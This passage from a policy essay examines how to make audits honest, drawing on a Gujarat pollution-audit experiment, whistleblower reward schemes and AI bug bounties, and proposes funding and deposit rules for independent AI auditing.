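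The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no auditor could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and a false report could end an auditor's career. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

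The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen 233 of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements were called backchecks.
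- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of these plants. The auditors had reported that 93% met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just under the limit:

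| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

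Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, emissions at the plants with assigned auditors were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

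An honest audit posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. When it found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but everyone in the reformed group got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that auditors and backcheckers might learn to collude if the scheme ran longer than two years.

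*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the researchers' funders, describes a second experiment that ran alongside the first. It roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

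### Whether the same reform would work for AI

AI evaluators have a similar conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they are funded by charitable money and payments from developers, who take part voluntarily and largely set the terms. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not get to test its next model. Pooled pay alone wouldn't solve this, because even an unpaid evaluator needs access. In Gujarat, a plant had to use the auditor it was assigned, and an AI scheme would need to require the same of developers.

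Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all measuring the same pollutants. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models, and many specialise. A lottery could send a group that studies biological weapons to assess a model's honesty. It would be better to draw lots among groups qualified for the task and keep each assignment for several years, since auditors need time to learn how a developer works.

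The accuracy bonus would need the most changes. A pollution reading has a unit, a standard instrument and a legal limit, so two competent people should get similar numbers. But an AI auditor might spend two weeks finding a rare and dangerous attack that a second team misses in two days. A bonus for agreement would then penalize the better auditor. The second team should instead try to reproduce the auditor's findings and also search independently. The auditor would lose pay for findings that can't be reproduced and for missing serious faults that the second team found easily.

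Even perfectly accurate audits would change little if nobody acted on them, as the second Gujarat experiment suggests. Few authorities have the power over AI developers that the regulator had over factories, but large customers could supply some of the pressure by refusing to buy a model without a recent audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* considers paying for audits through pools run by regulators, levies on the industry, or payments by business customers or insurers, but doesn't recommend a particular option. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want accurate findings, but mainly about harms they would have to pay for. Even a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with sales of $10 billion.

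Some evidence from finance suggests that rating agencies are more candid when they are paid by the people who use their ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

### What the law requires

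Most legal requirements to use outside evaluators still let the company under scrutiny choose them. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires outside evaluators only if the developer can find qualified ones. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers who sign the code and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is a valuable incentive.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. California's 2025 law on advanced AI makes large developers disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

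New York City went further with hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get an independent bias audit before using an automated tool to screen applicants, and to publish a summary of the audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had posted one. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

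### What accredited auditors and uninvited critics can each find

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for professional auditors with access to a model's internals and training process, and to the company's records and staff. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that for AI.

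A new body would accredit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as a public board oversees the accountants who audit American companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a developer. Their conclusions would expire if the model changed too much. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if governments or customers took up the proposal. That is a reason to get the cost estimates from someone else, though it doesn't weaken the argument about access.

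Auditors with inside access to a company could discover that it was using a dangerous model internally, or that its trained weights were easy to steal. An uninvited critic with only black-box access could not establish either.

But an auditor usually examines what the contract or the standard specifies. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST had tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. It began measuring this only after *Gender Shades*, which NIST had not commissioned. They also note that companies selling software to the police focus on what police officers want, while the people being policed may have quite different complaints. A campaign group can investigate those complaints without first persuading anyone that they are in scope.

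Privileged access can also hide a fault. A developer may exempt an auditor's account from its usual limits and bans to speed up testing. The auditor then can't tell whether the developer would catch an ordinary customer who spread a harmful project over several accounts. Someone testing from ordinary accounts can find out, but risks having those accounts closed.

Uninvited critics are also the only ones available when a developer refuses to cooperate. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports no known case of outsiders testing a Chinese model before its release, but anyone can test the many Chinese models that are free to download.

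Accreditation could exclude these critics. Raji and colleagues complain that the Digital Services Act reserves special data access for academic researchers, and that several American proposals leave outside auditing to regulators without the staff to do it. A law that protected only accredited testers would also shut out other critics, and would remove a free check on the auditors. If a student finds a serious fault in a model that an auditor has just approved, the student has in effect done a backcheck, and the accrediting body should count the missed fault against the auditor.

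### Paying employees who come forward

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor or critic does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first exposed it. In the 152 cases that someone other than the company's own management or board brought to light, the shares were:

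| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The figure for short sellers is partly a guess. Short sellers often stay hidden, so the researchers credited them with any case where short selling had been unusually heavy beforehand. The table also leaves out undiscovered frauds.

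Auditors had little reason to expose a client's fraud. Half of those who did lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% when someone else exposed the fraud, and they did not clearly win new clients to make up for it. Journalists who broke a story, by contrast, tended to get better jobs.

Money made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. The percentages imply only about 17 health care cases, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it persisted after allowing for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. Health care also did not have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits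 than other industries.

Whistleblowers can receive very large rewards. Dyck and colleagues give an average of $46.7 million, though it comes from just three settled cases. Retaliation is more predictable, since 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, forced out or given different duties.

Rewards may prevent fraud as well as expose it. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis examined several successful whistleblower cases involving Medicare, the American health programme for older people. The settlements totalled $1.9 billion, and the estimated savings from deterring further fraud were nearly $19 billion. Because these cases all succeeded, the average whistleblower case probably saves much less.

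The SEC has run a similar scheme for securities violations since 2011. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person who volunteers original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. The information can come from independent analysis as well as inside knowledge, so an outsider can qualify. The SEC can reduce an award if the person took part in the offence or delayed reporting it, which makes it less attractive to wait while a fraud grows. It reduced eight awards for delay in the 2025 financial year.

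The payouts vary greatly from year to year:

| Financial year | People who received awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | over $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | over $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | over $158 million |

The 2024 figures come from Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Two people received about $98 million of that year's total. The 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), published by another such firm.

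Most people who send a tip get nothing. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, including some 12,000 from two people. It can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five that year. Even a good tip may earn nothing. One whistleblower saved investigators considerable time but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money from the offender.

Awards also depend on how willing the SEC is to bring cases. It brought only 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, with penalties and repayments of about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

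An employee of an AI developer could claim an SEC award by proving that the company had lied to investors about its safety tests. But if the company had told investors nothing false, the employee would get no award, even with evidence that a model was dangerous. A reward for AI safety information would need a law that defined the offence and set a fine large enough to share with the whistleblower.

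### What AI developers pay for flaws

Developers already pay outsiders who find certain kinds of flaw. These are some of the larger offers from 2025:

| Programme | What qualified | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | Flaws in its software and services | $100,000 |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | One prompt that defeats the safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions | $25,000 |
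| Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge | One prompt that defeats the safeguards at all eight levels | $20,000 |
| Google's AI bounty | Mainly attacks that make its AI products take harmful actions or leak data | $30,000 |

About 340 people entered Anthropic's challenge and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through every level, and the winners received $55,000 in total. That is about $15 per hour of entrants' work, so Anthropic got a lot of testing cheaply. The people who failed earned nothing, although their failures were useful evidence that the safeguards were hard to beat.

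Bounties rarely cover biased answers, bad medical advice or misleading claims by the developer. Some also require secrecy. OpenAI's biology bounties were open only to approved applicants who signed a confidentiality agreement, which is sensible for work on biological weapons. The same condition on a bounty for bad medical advice would let the developer pay for a finding and keep it from the public. A developer that offers a bounty is also paying its own critics, so an independent fund would be better placed to reward critics who want to publish.

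An independent bounty gives a critic much less to gain from exaggerating than a short position does, because somebody checks the claim before the critic gets paid. But a bounty can't match the market's rewards. The fund in the first section's example made $525,000 from a 7% fall in a share price.

### A bounty with a deposit

Bounties attract worthless reports, especially now that AI can write a plausible one in seconds. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of such reports. One remedy is to ask for a deposit, which the critic loses if the report is false.

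Let *B* be the bounty, *D* the deposit, *k* the cost of preparing a report and *p* the chance that the fund confirms it. Submitting pays, on average, when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*D* + *k*, or *p* > (*D* + *k*) / (*B* + *D*)

With a bounty of $5,000, the lowest confirmation rate at which submitting pays is:

| Deposit | Careful report ($200 of work) | AI-written report ($5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.1% |
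| $500 | 13% | 9% |
| $1,000 | 20% | 17% |
| $2,500 | 36% | 33% |

Suppose a fund could receive three kinds of report in a year. Experts would send 60, of which 60% are right. Amateurs would send 140, of which 15% are right. People using AI to write reports in bulk would send 800, of which 1% are right. Each report costs the fund $150 to check, and people submit only if they expect to profit.

| | No deposit | $500 deposit | $1,000 deposit |
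|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 | 200 | 60 |
| Flaws confirmed | 65 | 57 | 36 |
| Bounties | $325,000 | $285,000 | $180,000 |
| Checking | $150,000 | $30,000 | $9,000 |
| Deposits kept | $0 | −$71,500 | −$24,000 |
| Net cost | $475,000 | $243,500 | $165,000 |
| Net cost per flaw | $7,308 | $4,272 | $4,583 |

A $500 deposit stops the bulk reports, and the fund misses only eight flaws as a result. A $1,000 deposit also drives away the amateurs, so the fund misses another 21 flaws and pays slightly more for each one it finds.

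The calculation holds only if everyone can afford to lose the deposit. Suppose a student has $1,000 in savings and submits reports that are right 40% of the time. With a $500 deposit, each report earns the student an average of $1,500 after costs, but there is a 36% chance that the first two both fail and use up the savings. A security firm with the same success rate could send 20 reports and would have less than a 1% chance of losing money overall. The deposit would therefore exclude the student for lack of money, even though the student's reports are as accurate as the firm's.

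Larger bounties make this worse. If the fund offered $50,000 for a grave flaw and kept the deposit at $500, a careful report would be worth sending even with only a 1.4% chance of success. Keeping the threshold at 13% would require a deposit of about $7,000.

The fund could waive the deposit for a critic's first two reports, after checking the critic's identity so that nobody can claim the waiver again under a new name. A university or charity could also pay the deposit for researchers it trusts. If a critic made an honest mistake and supplied a complete log, the fund could return the deposit, keeping it only for fabricated or careless reports. Returning deposits this way would bring back some weak reports, but few people who send reports in bulk would bother to produce a genuine log.

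The developer should not judge the reports or keep the lost deposits. If it did both, it would earn $500 each time it rejected a report. Critics should also be able to report a flaw without a deposit if they give up the bounty.
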